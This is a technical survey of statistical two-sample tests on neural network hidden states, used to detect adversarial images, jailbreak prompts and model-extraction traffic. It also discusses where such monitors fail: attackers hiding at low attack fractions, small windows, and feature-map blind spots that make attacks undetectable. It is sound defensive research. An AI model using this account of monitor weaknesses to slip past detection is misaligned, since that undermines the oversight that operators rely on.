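# Calibrated two-sample tests on neural network activations and the role of an attack-free reference set

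## Two-sample tests, hidden states and the reference set

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same probability distribution. Biologists use such tests to check whether measurements of the same tissue from two laboratories are similar enough to analyze together (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, 2012). Security researchers apply them to vectors that represent a neural network's inputs and are often taken from inside the network. They hope to detect an attack by how it changes the overall distribution of inputs.

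Suppose a company that serves a language model has the hidden states of 10,000 ordinary prompts and of the last 300 prompts it received. A hidden state, or activation vector, is the list of numbers that a chosen layer of the network computes for an input. The company wants to test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce. The stored sample of ordinary prompts is the reference set, of size $n$, and the new inputs tested together are the batch, of size $m$. A reference set is attack-free, or clean, if it contains no attack inputs, and the company usually has to assume that its reference set is clean. An attack input may be a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it, or one of thousands of queries sent to copy a model. The attack fraction, $\eta$, is the share of attack inputs in the batch, and the contamination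 rate, $\varepsilon$, is their share in the reference set, which is ideally zero.

Testing inputs in groups is useful when no single input reveals the attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) presents a monitor against model extraction, in which an attacker collects a model's answers and trains a substitute on them. The attackers' queries often look innocent because they draw on Wikipedia text, standard question sets or ordinary medical questions. They form a pattern only in bulk, so the monitor compares windows of 1,500 queries with a store of benign ones. A separate sentence encoder, which is a small network, turns each query into a vector. The monitor doesn't use the hidden states of the model under attack, but the statistical problem is the same.

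### From an input to a vector

The tests described here need one vector per input. An image classifier already computes one in its penultimate layer, just before the output. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a detector for adversarial images, takes its features from that layer, as earlier detectors of the same type do.

A language model is more awkward. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes a vector for every token. A prompt of 200 tokens, passed through a model with 32 layers, leaves 6,400 vectors behind. The defender has to choose a layer and then reduce the vectors of that layer, $h_1, \dots, h_T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, to one. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, write the two commonest rules as

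$$\bar h_{\text{last}} = h_T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t .$$

The reason to use the last token is causal masking. In most current language models, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state depends on the whole text. That is why the last token is the default in *Follow the Features* (2026), a study of how to select training data, where it also did slightly better than the average. But the last token is often a full stop or a piece of formatting. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), averages worked better than last-token vectors, which were sensitive to position and punctuation. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also reports that last-token vectors were unstable from one model to another.

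*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that averaging dilutes any signal present in only a few tokens. This drawback matters particularly for attacks. An attack string of 10 tokens in a 400-token prompt supplies 2.5% of the average, although the states of later tokens may carry some trace of it. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens, preserves brief signals but is more sensitive to outliers. In that study's experiments on recognising environmental, social and governance content, the last token did best on the environmental task and max pooling did best on the other two.

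The answer may also depend on whether the defender uses tokens from the prompt or from the model's response. Wang and colleagues gave picture captions to the model Qwen3-14B and measured how closely the arrangement of its hidden states matched the arrangement of the pictures in an image model. Averaging over the 128 tokens that the model generated gave a closer match than any individual token. Averaging over the prompt tokens was no better than using the best tokens near the prompt's end, and the averaged prompt vectors scored 0.184, against 0.410 for the averaged generated ones. A monitor could thus get richer vectors by waiting for the model's response, but it would then raise the alarm only after the model has begun to answer. However, none of these comparisons involved attacks. They measure how well a vector preserves meaning or serves some other task, and a vector that does this well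 might still lose the trace of an attack.

There is also no agreed best layer. Wang and colleagues use the final one, while *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes classifiers that first combine the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers, either by a fixed rule or with learned weights. To detect hallucinations, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, skip the reduction and treat the token vectors themselves as the two samples, with the prompt's tokens as the reference and the response's tokens as the batch. Their statistic counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour in the pooled data is also a reference point. This test compares two parts of one exchange, whereas a traffic monitor compares two sets of many exchanges.

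### Hypotheses, errors and the p-value

The reference vectors are drawn from a distribution $P$ and the batch from a distribution $Q$. The null hypothesis is $H_0: P = Q$, and the alternative is that the two differ. The defender computes a test statistic, a number that measures how far the batch differs from the reference set, and raises an alarm (rejects the null hypothesis) if it exceeds a threshold.

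Such a rule can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is an alarm when $P = Q$. Its probability is the false-alarm rate, and the defender chooses a limit for it, $\alpha$, commonly 5%. A Type II error is the absence of an alarm when the distributions differ. Power is the probability of an alarm when they differ. A 5% limit is high for continuous monitoring, because a company that tests a new batch every ten minutes runs 144 tests a day and should expect about seven false alarms daily from ordinary traffic.

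The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The test raises an alarm at level $\alpha$ exactly when the p-value is at most $\alpha$. The probability that a batch is clean also depends on how common attacks are and how strongly they move the statistic, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that the batch is clean.

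A defender can fix the false-alarm rate in advance without knowing anything about the attack, but Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ. They draw $m^2$ values from $P$ and let $Q$ be the distribution that picks one of those stored values at random. $P$ and $Q$ may be very different, since $Q$ covers only a finite list. Yet more than half of the time, a batch of $m$ draws from $Q$ contains no stored value twice, and such a batch has the same distribution as a fresh sample from $P$, so no statistic can tell them apart. Any power figure therefore applies only to a particular kind of attack and batch size, and the absence of alarms is weak evidence of clean traffic until someone has measured the monitor's power against the attacks in question.

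### The maximum mean discrepancy

The simplest statistic is the difference between the two averages, but it does not register a batch that has the same average as the reference set and a different spread. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues developed into a family of tests, can pick up differences of any kind. It starts from a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that gives a similarity score for two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

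$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance at which two points stop counting as similar. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn independently from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$, let $s_{PP}$ be the expectation of $k(x,x')$, $s_{QQ}$ that of $k(y,y')$ and $s_{PQ}$ that of $k(x,y)$. The squared MMD is

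$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = s_{PP} + s_{QQ} - 2\,s_{PQ} .$$

The first term is the average similarity between two ordinary inputs, the second is the average similarity between two inputs of the kind found in the batch, and the last is the average similarity between an ordinary input and a batch input. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the three averages are equal and the expression is zero. If they differ, inputs tend to resemble their own kind more than the other, so the expression is positive.

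A kernel of this type corresponds to a mapping $\phi$ of each point into a space with very many, often infinitely many, dimensions, where $k(x,x')$ is the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$. Let $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ be the average positions of the two distributions in that space. The MMD is the distance between these averages, and expanding $\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2$ gives the three terms above. The name comes from an equivalent definition of the MMD as the largest difference between a function's mean under $P$ and its mean under $Q$, over a certain class of smooth functions.

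In practice the defender has samples only. The unbiased estimator replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two sums leave out each point's comparison with itself, which would inflate them because a point is perfectly similar to itself. "Unbiased" means that the estimate averages out to the true value over many repetitions. A single estimate can therefore be negative when the true value is at or near zero, even though a squared distance cannot be. The amount of computation grows with the square of the pooled sample size, so 10,000 reference inputs and 300 new ones make about 53 million distinct pairs. The estimator allows $n$ and $m$ to differ, but much of the theory on choosing a good kernel assumes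 they are equal, which would force a company to throw away most of its reference set. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends that theory to samples of different sizes.

The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical; kernels with this property are called characteristic. A polynomial kernel of degree two lacks this property and gives zero for any two distributions with the same means and variances, even if one has far heavier tails. The bandwidth also matters, because hardly any two points count as similar if it is too small, and nearly all of them do if it is too large. Liu and colleagues start from the median heuristic, a rule of thumb that bases the bandwidth on the typical distance between benign points. They then average four kernels with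 bandwidths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times that value, so that the test does not rely on a single bandwidth.

A kernel that can in principle detect every difference may still work poorly on small samples. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) used the MMD to check whether companies that offer a language model serve the published version, comparing the model's output texts and not its hidden states. One of their kernels scores 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Given enough data it will detect any difference, but two long texts are almost never identical, so a small sample usually contains no matches. A cruder kernel counts the positions where two texts have the same token. It cannot separate every pair of distributions, but it reached a median power of 77.4% with an average of 10 samples per prompt in simulations where Gao and colleagues compressed openly available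 models or watermarked their output. It was much weaker at detecting one mild form of compression, storing the weights as 16-bit numbers.

### The permutation test

An MMD of 0.02 means nothing on its own. To set a threshold the defender must know which values are usual when $P = Q$, and these depend on the unknown distribution of the activations. The permutation test gets round this by using the data as their own yardstick. Zhou and colleagues set out the procedure in the form that most detectors of this kind follow:

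1. Compute the statistic for the actual reference set and the actual batch.
2. Pool all $n + m$ vectors.
3. Shuffle the pool at random, label the first $n$ vectors "reference" and the other $m$ "batch", and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are $R$ shuffled statistics.
5. Compute the p-value from the formula below, and raise an alarm if it is at most $\alpha$.

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled statistics at least as large as the observed one}\}}{R+1}$$

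The justification is exchangeability, the property that reordering the pooled data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If all $n + m$ vectors are independent draws from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "batch" carry no information, and the actual labelling is equivalent to one more random labelling. The observed statistic is then one of $R + 1$ values, each equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top 5% is at most 5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this result for any function of the data fixed beforehand, so it covers the MMD, a difference of means or a nearest-neighbour count, in any number of dimensions. The result requires exchangeability, which fails when inputs depend on one another, as the prompts of a single conversation do.

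The two added ones in the formula look like a technicality. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why they are not. Without them, the p-value is the plain share of shuffles that reach the observed value, and this can be exactly zero, although the original arrangement of the data is itself one of the possible arrangements. They calculate that for random draws under the null hypothesis the uncorrected rule has a true false-alarm rate of

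$$\frac{\lfloor R\alpha \rfloor + 1}{R+1},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 shuffles and a limit of 5% the true rate is 5.9%, a small excess. With 100 shuffles and a limit of 0.1% it is about 1%, ten times the intended rate. Phipson and Smyth had genetics in mind: test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 of them will show a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect. A company that tests 30,000 batches of harmless traffic is in the same position.

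The corrected p-value keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ for any number of shuffles $R$, but it can never be smaller than $1/(R+1)$. An alarm at 5% therefore requires at least 19 shuffles, and an alarm at 0.1% requires at least 999. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves that the p-value remains valid even if the shuffles don't range over every possible order, as long as the collection of orders, including the original, is exchangeable.

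Six numbers are enough to carry out the whole test by hand. Let the reference values be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the batch values 0.9 and 1.0, and take as the statistic the mean of the batch minus the mean of the reference set. The observed value is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. There are 15 ways to choose which two of the six values form the batch, so random shuffles are unnecessary and one can go through all the splits. The runner-up puts 0.4 and 1.0 in the batch and gives 0.325. Only the observed split reaches 0.70, and the p-value is 1/15, about 0.067. (Counting orders gives the same answer: of the 720 orders of six values, 48 produce each split, and 48/720 is 1/15.)

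At a limit of 5%, the test therefore raises no alarm, although the two groups do not overlap. A better statistic would not help, because the number of points limits how small the p-value can be. With a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma = 0.5$, the three averages in the squared MMD are 0.937 within the reference set, 0.980 within the batch and 0.386 between them, so the estimate is 0.937 + 0.980 − 2 × 0.386, or about 1.15. This is also the largest value among the 15 splits, so the p-value is again 1/15. A fifth reference value would raise the number of splits to 21 and lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.048. A batch of one input needs at least 19 reference values to reach 5%. With thousands of reference inputs, the number of shuffles sets the smallest possible p-value instead.

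### What an alarm leaves open

Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the batch and the reference set come from different distributions, but an attack is only one possible cause. Zhou and colleagues, whose detector is meant for adversarial images, say that their procedure tests whether distributions are equal, not whether anything adversarial is present. A benign shift, which is a change in the input distribution that no attack caused, may also cause a rejection, for example when a new group of customers arrives or the school year starts.

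An alarm also does not identify which inputs caused it. The p-value applies to the batch as a whole, so if 15 of 300 prompts were attacks, all 300 share the same p-value. Liu and colleagues accept this and design their monitor to flag a window of traffic for an operator to examine. Zhou and colleagues split their statistics into a contribution from each input, so that an investigator can begin with the inputs that raised the total most. The false-alarm guarantee covers only the batch, and they leave a formal analysis of the individual contributions to future work.

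## The view that a general-purpose test on network features is enough

A company that can accept alarms whose cause is uncertain might use the test unchanged. It would take hidden states from a network it already runs, compute a standard statistic such as the MMD, and set the threshold by permutation. On this view, nothing more specialised is necessary, because a network trained to classify images well must already have learned features that separate relevant from irrelevant information. The defender needs no attack examples or second model, and every improvement in the network also improves the monitor.

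The view combines two claims, that standard tests lose power on raw inputs and that features from a trained network restore it. The first claim has good support, and the second holds in many experiments, though too few of them involve attacks.

### The loss of power in high dimensions

The MMD test can lose power on high-dimensional data such as 32 by 32 pixel colour images, each of which is a list of 3,072 numbers. Gretton and colleagues proved that the error of the MMD estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the number of dimensions, but the true MMD also tends to shrink as the number of dimensions grows. An estimate accurate to 0.01 easily separates a true value of 0.1 from zero, but it cannot separate 0.001 from zero. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argued in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the many readers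 who took the proof to mean the test works equally well in any dimension had confused estimation with testing.

How fast the true value shrinks depends on how one extends an example from one dimension to many. In one simple example, two Gaussian distributions have variance 1 in every direction, and one is centred at the origin. In one dimension the other is centred at 1. In $d$ dimensions it could be centred at $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ or at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. With the second choice, each coordinate adds evidence. Gretton and colleagues used that choice in an experiment and saw power fall only slowly. Reddi and colleagues consider it too generous and propose holding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant. The KL divergence is the average evidence an observation gives about which of two distributions produced it. Here it equals half the squared distance between the centres, so it stays at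 1/2 for the first choice and grows to $d/2$ for the second.

Reddi and colleagues held the KL divergence constant and found that power fell as the dimension rose, at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic gave the highest power for Gaussian samples, but much larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, so the heuristic isn't a safe general rule.

The Gaussian case is simple enough to work out exactly. With the kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\gamma^2)$ and centres one unit apart,

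$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\left(1+\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\right)^{-d/2}\left(1-e^{-1/(\gamma^2+4)}\right).$$

Setting $\gamma=\sqrt d$, roughly as the median heuristic does, gives 0.0027 in 100 dimensions and 0.00027 in 1,000. The estimate's chance variation shrinks only about threefold. A tenfold rise in dimension therefore cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to about a third, and the defender needs roughly three times as many inputs to compensate.

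Reddi and colleagues left a complete theory to future work. Five years later, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described the behaviour of these tests in high dimensions as largely unexplored. It also considers the related problem of testing whether two vectors are independent. In high dimensions, a standard distance-based test for this has only trivial power when the vectors depend on each other nonlinearly but their coordinates are uncorrelated. A statistic that can in principle detect every kind of difference may therefore detect only the simplest kinds in practice.

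Hidden states are also high-dimensional. The penultimate layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 coordinates, and a language model's hidden state often has several thousand. No function of the input can raise the KL divergence between two distributions, so a network cannot add evidence that the input lacks. It can, however, drop the directions in which ordinary inputs and attacks look alike and enlarge those in which they differ. The case for features depends on whether a network trained for some other purpose happens to keep the directions in which they differ.

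### Early evidence from image classifiers

The first relevant studies used small image classifiers and mostly tested accidental changes, such as noise or blur. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, but later detectors use much of their method.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, built a pipeline with two interchangeable stages. The first stage turns each image into a shorter list of numbers. They tried principal components, random projections, autoencoders (networks that compress an image, here to 32 numbers, and then reconstruct it) and the output probabilities of a ResNet-18 classifier. The second stage compares the shortened lists from the two samples, either with a permutation test on the MMD or with a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each coordinate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is

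$$Z=\sup_z \left|F_P(z)-F_Q(z)\right|,$$

where $F_P(z)$ is the share of reference values at or below $z$ and $F_Q(z)$ the corresponding share of the batch. It is the largest gap between the two curves. Testing $K$ coordinates gives $K$ chances of a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction and raise an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$. For the ten output probabilities of a ten-class model that means 0.005 at a 5% limit. For 3,072 pixel values it would mean 0.000016, which is one more reason to shorten the list first.

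They changed handwritten digits and small colour photographs in ten ways, including noise, rotation, the removal of most images of one class, and adversarial perturbation. For most types of change they altered 10%, 50% or all of the images. For some of the combinations, the table gives the share of simulated shifts that each one detected.

| Features | Test | 100 new images | 1,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
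| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% |
| Raw pixels | One test per coordinate | 36% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% |
| Classifier's output probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% |
| Classifier's output probabilities | One test per coordinate | 47% | 70% |

Testing each coordinate of the classifier's outputs separately did best overall, so anyone who already runs a classifier can also use it to detect shift. The other results give less support to the idea that training makes features useful. With the MMD, the best features came from an autoencoder with random weights, and the trained classifier's outputs did worse than raw pixels at 1,000 images. The choice of test evidently matters as much as the choice of features.

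For adversarial images alone, the best combination detected 83% of cases with 1,000 images, and the MMD on the untrained autoencoder detected 40%. Shifts were much harder to detect when only 10% of the images differed. The best combination then detected 54% of them with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit that case better.

They also ran the pipeline on the standard MNIST split into training and test images, which was assumed to be random, and it raised an alarm. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. Comparing the training and test sixes directly gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. The difference didn't affect the classifier's accuracy, and hardly anyone would notice it by eye. A sensitive general-purpose test will find such differences in ordinary traffic too.

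Rabanser and colleagues used the end of the network. Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, moved one step inward, to the last hidden layer, and asked only whether the two samples have the same average there. Write $\phi(x)$ for the hidden state of input $x$ and $D$ for the difference between the average hidden states of the two samples. Their first statistic is

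$$S=\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\lVert D\rVert^2 ,$$

which is the squared MMD, up to the scaling factor and the handling of self-comparisons, with the kernel $k(x,x')=\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$. Their second statistic, $T$, replaces $\lVert D\rVert^2$ with $D^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}D$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pooled hidden states. A difference along a direction in which hidden states normally vary little therefore counts for more.

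Both statistics take time proportional to the number of inputs, whereas the usual MMD estimate takes time proportional to its square. For $S$, Kirchler and colleagues found that permutations were the fastest way to compute a p-value. For $T$, they reduce the hidden states to about $\sqrt{(n+m)/2}$ principal components and then use the statistic's limiting distribution, which is chi-squared. With 10,000 reference inputs and a batch of 300, that is about 72 components. On audio recordings, photographs and three-dimensional brain scans, the tests' rate of missed differences was up to 35 percentage points lower than that of the closest competitors, which included kernel tests.

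Comparing averages can miss some differences, and Kirchler and colleagues compensate for this through their choice of network. They prove that the chance of missing a difference goes to zero as the amount of data grows, provided that the network has learned to separate two auxiliary distributions close to the two being tested. A researcher comparing healthy and diseased brains can often find such auxiliary data, but a defender who has never seen the attack cannot. The defender can only hope that a network trained on something else will work, without the guarantee that the proof provides.

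Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, look for more information in the layers before the output. For a chosen layer they record how strongly each input neuron drives each output neuron, that is, the weight $W_{ji}$ of the connection multiplied by the activation $h_i(x)$. They average these values over the training images of each class $c$, and then measure how far a new image lies from each class average. The weights factor out of the formula, so their measure amounts to a weighted distance between hidden states:

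$$\mathrm{MAGDiff}_c(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j W_{ji}^2\Big)\big(h_i(x)-\bar h_{c,i}\big)^2}.$$

A coordinate counts for more if the next layer gives it large weights. Each image gets ten numbers, one per class, and the rest of the procedure is the same as with the classifier's outputs in *Failing Loudly*, so the comparison isolates the effect of the features. Averaged over datasets and types of shift, the new features raised power from 24.7% to 40.7% with 100 images and from 59.2% to 80.4% with 1,000. For the strongest blur on the handwritten digits, power was 5.3% with the output probabilities and 92.4% with the new features.

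The new features brought no improvement when only the proportions of the classes changed. On pictures of clothing, features from the last layer did slightly worse than the output probabilities (44.9% against 46.2%), while features from two layers further back reached 53.7%. Arnal and colleagues suggest that each layer may lose some information on the way to the output. They tested noise, blur and geometric distortion, but no attacks.

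### The dispute over adversarial images

Adversarial images are a harder case because someone has designed them to look ordinary. A typical attack may change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 intensity levels, too little for most people to notice, and still make the classifier err. In 2017 Grosse and colleagues proposed using the MMD to detect such images. Carlini and Wagner tested this that year and found that the MMD usually failed to detect them. This was puzzling because the MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only for identical distributions.

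*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and found the same failure, which it attributes to how earlier researchers had used the test. They applied a Gaussian kernel to whole images, which treats all regions of the data alike and needs many observations to detect a small difference. They did not tune the kernel's bandwidth for power. They also calibrated the test by permutation, which assumes independent inputs, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one original.

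To replace the kernel, Gao and colleagues take features from the penultimate layer of the classifier, $\phi(x)$, and define

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\lambda)\,s(x,y)+\lambda\big]\,q(x,y).$$

Here $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Two images count as highly similar only if they are similar in both respects. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the kernel characteristic, so two different image distributions have a positive MMD even if their feature distributions are the same. Gao and colleagues call the result the semantic-aware MMD, or SAMMD.

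The classifier stays fixed, and only $\lambda$ and the two bandwidths need tuning. For equal samples of size $n$, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{C\tau}-\frac{r}{\sqrt n\,C\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $\tau$ measures the chance variation of the statistic, $r$ is the alarm threshold for $n$ times the estimate, and $C$ is a constant. For large $n$ the first term dominates, so they choose the three numbers that maximise $\mathrm{MMD}^2/\tau$ on one part of the data and run the test on the rest, a division that becomes costly when batches are small.

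They chose the layer by comparing the MMD between ordinary and adversarial images at five places in a ResNet-18. Among the convolutional layers, the MMD was largest in the last block. It was larger still in the penultimate layer, which also has fewer coordinates. Arnal and colleagues got better results further from the output, but the two findings need not conflict. An adversarial attack is designed to change the output, so its effect should be largest near there, whereas noise and blur alter the pixels and their effect may fade in later layers. A larger MMD also does not necessarily mean higher power, because the chance variation differs from layer to layer.

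In tests with 500 images per sample, the new statistic had the highest power against all six attacks that Gao and colleagues tried on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It also did best on photographs of house numbers and on a larger dataset with a larger network. Its false-alarm rate was 5.3% on the house numbers and 4.9% on the larger dataset, close to the limit of 5%. When they used the MMD with two other kinds of features common in detectors of adversarial images, false alarms rose far above 5%, so features that work well for scoring single images may not suit a two-sample test. The new test took about 12.5 seconds to tune and run, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain Gaussian version and 47 seconds for a test that learns its own deep kernel.

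The features also worked when they came from a different classifier than the one under attack. Gao and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which the attacker knows about the test. When they altered images to lower the criterion used to tune the test, 89% of the images still fooled the classifier. When they altered images to lower the criterion and fool the classifier at the same time, 61% fooled it. The test detected both kinds. However, the test retunes its kernel on each batch, so the simulated attacker could target only a version with fixed settings. An attacker who could anticipate the tuning might do better.

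As a remedy for dependence, Gao and colleagues replace the permutations with a wild bootstrap. Instead of shuffling labels, this procedure multiplies each pair's contribution to the statistic by random weights that average zero, and repeats this many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance. The weights follow the rule

$$W_t=e^{-1/\ell}\,W_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-e^{-2/\ell}}\;\epsilon_t ,$$

where the $\epsilon_t$ are independent standard normal numbers. Neighbouring inputs receive similar weights if $\ell$ is large, so the procedure preserves any dependence between them.

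The dependence is real but modest by their own measure. A score of dependence between random groups of 500 images rose from $2.19 \times 10^{-4}$ for ordinary images to about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for the most strongly altered ones, an increase of roughly 14%. They then set $\ell$ to 0.2 by looking for a false-alarm rate near 5% on ordinary images. At that value the correlation between successive weights is $e^{-5}$, less than 1%, so the weights are almost independent. This is expected from a setting tuned on independent images, and it does not show how well the remedy would work under strong dependence.

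It is also unclear how much this third cause explains. Gao and colleagues report excess false alarms when both samples consist of adversarial images. A monitor with a clean reference set never makes that comparison, and if the batch is full of attacks, an alarm is correct anyway. Nor can an inflated alarm rate explain why the earlier tests failed to raise an alarm. The failure that Carlini and Wagner observed must therefore come from the kernel and its tuning. Here the evidence favours the penultimate-layer features. Gao and colleagues confirmed their value even when using a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth, and rival tests on pixels or newly learned features remained weaker even with the wild bootstrap added.

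The dispute therefore ended with the view partly confirmed. With modest tuning, the MMD can detect adversarial images from a trained classifier's features, but the fully generic version on raw images fails, as its critics said.

### Language models

The monitor of Liu and colleagues applies the same approach to text and sets its threshold by comparing benign traffic with other benign traffic. It needs even less tuning than SAMMD because its encoder and bandwidth rule are both off the shelf. For each window, it draws 20 benign groups of the same size, computes the MMD between the window and each group, and averages the results so that no single group determines the result.

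Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods. The monitor raised an alarm on 0.3% of benign windows and on all windows that consisted purely of attack queries. A company that tests a window every ten minutes would see about three false alarms a week at that rate. Power depended on the attack fraction $\eta$:

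| Attack fraction | MMD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The headline figure of 90.5% is the unweighted average of the MMD's power over the five attack fractions. At three of the five, all 25% or more, the monitor detected every attack, so the average is a poor guide to how well it detects a patient attacker who hides among many customers.

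The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the benign average relative to the usual spread, was the strongest of six rival methods. At a 5% attack fraction, it caught more attacks than the MMD but raised false alarms about 50 times as often, so this result doesn't settle which has more power there. Loosening the MMD's threshold also increases its power. On five of the pairings, letting its false-alarm rate rise from 0% to 1.6% raised its power at a 5% attack fraction from 74.4% to 83.6%. At attack fractions of 10% and 25%, the MMD caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the Mahalanobis distance.

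These results depended on testing queries in bulk. When Liu and colleagues scored the extraction queries one at a time, one published anomaly detector had an area under the ROC curve of 49.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance reached 70.1. The windows also had to be large. On the same five pairings, tests on windows of 100 queries detected 1.2% of cases at a 5% attack fraction and 4.8% at 10%, compared with 74.4% and 93.6% for windows of 1,500.

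The averages varied little across five different encoders, with false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.7% and average power between 89.8% and 94.1%. Power varied more at the 5% attack fraction, from 52.0% to 72.1%. The defender cannot tell in advance which encoder will best detect the next attack.

A more serious reservation is that the monitor may have detected differences in subject and style rather than attacks. In several pairings the attack queries derive from Wikipedia text, while the ordinary queries come from a single benchmark, such as a collection of film reviews. A general-purpose test will separate encyclopaedia prose from film reviews whether or not anyone is stealing a model. At low attack fractions, attacks were harder to detect in the pairings where the two kinds of text were more alike, as one would expect if the monitor responds to subject and style. Real traffic mixes many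 subjects and styles, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover the full range of production traffic.

There is no comparable evidence yet from the hidden states of the model under attack. The closest use of the MMD on a language model's own states is to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the supplied source text does not support. In *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) compare the states of the prompt's tokens with those of the response's tokens, hypothesizing that an invented answer moves further from its source. The sample points are tokens, as in *ASK-NN*.

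Successive tokens depend on each other, so Oblovatny and colleagues also use the wild bootstrap, with $\ell=1$, which gives neighbouring weights a correlation of about 0.37. They take the vectors from single attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that gather information from other tokens, because the signal seemed less distinct in whole-layer states. With the model Mistral-7B, the method scored 0.93 on one question-answering dataset (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 0.69 and 0.60 on two datasets with longer texts. The best rival methods scored within 0.01 of it on all three datasets.

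The result shows that differences between groups of hidden states can carry useful information about a language model's behaviour. It gives weaker support to the idea that a general-purpose test is enough, because Oblovatny and colleagues use labelled examples to pick the best heads, at most six. They can take the labels from a related task, detecting contradictions between sentences, but a defender against unknown attacks has no comparable source of labels available. They also use the p-value to rank responses rather than to run a test with a fixed false-alarm rate. The hidden states of a prompt and its response rarely have identical distributions, even when the response is accurate.

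### Blind spots of the feature map

All these methods share a limit that no choice of kernel on the features can remove. Let $X$ be an ordinary input and $Y$ an input from the batch's distribution. If $\phi(X)$ and $\phi(Y)$ have the same distribution, then every statistic computed from the features has the same distribution with or without the attack. The probability of an alarm during the attack then equals the false-alarm rate, whatever the batch size.

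Such cases are easy to construct, because a feature map sends many different inputs to the same vector. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this, but guess that accidental shifts of this kind are exceedingly rare. They also state that they do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks. Arnal and colleagues note that almost any change in the inputs will cause some change in the features, but that nothing guarantees it is large enough to detect.

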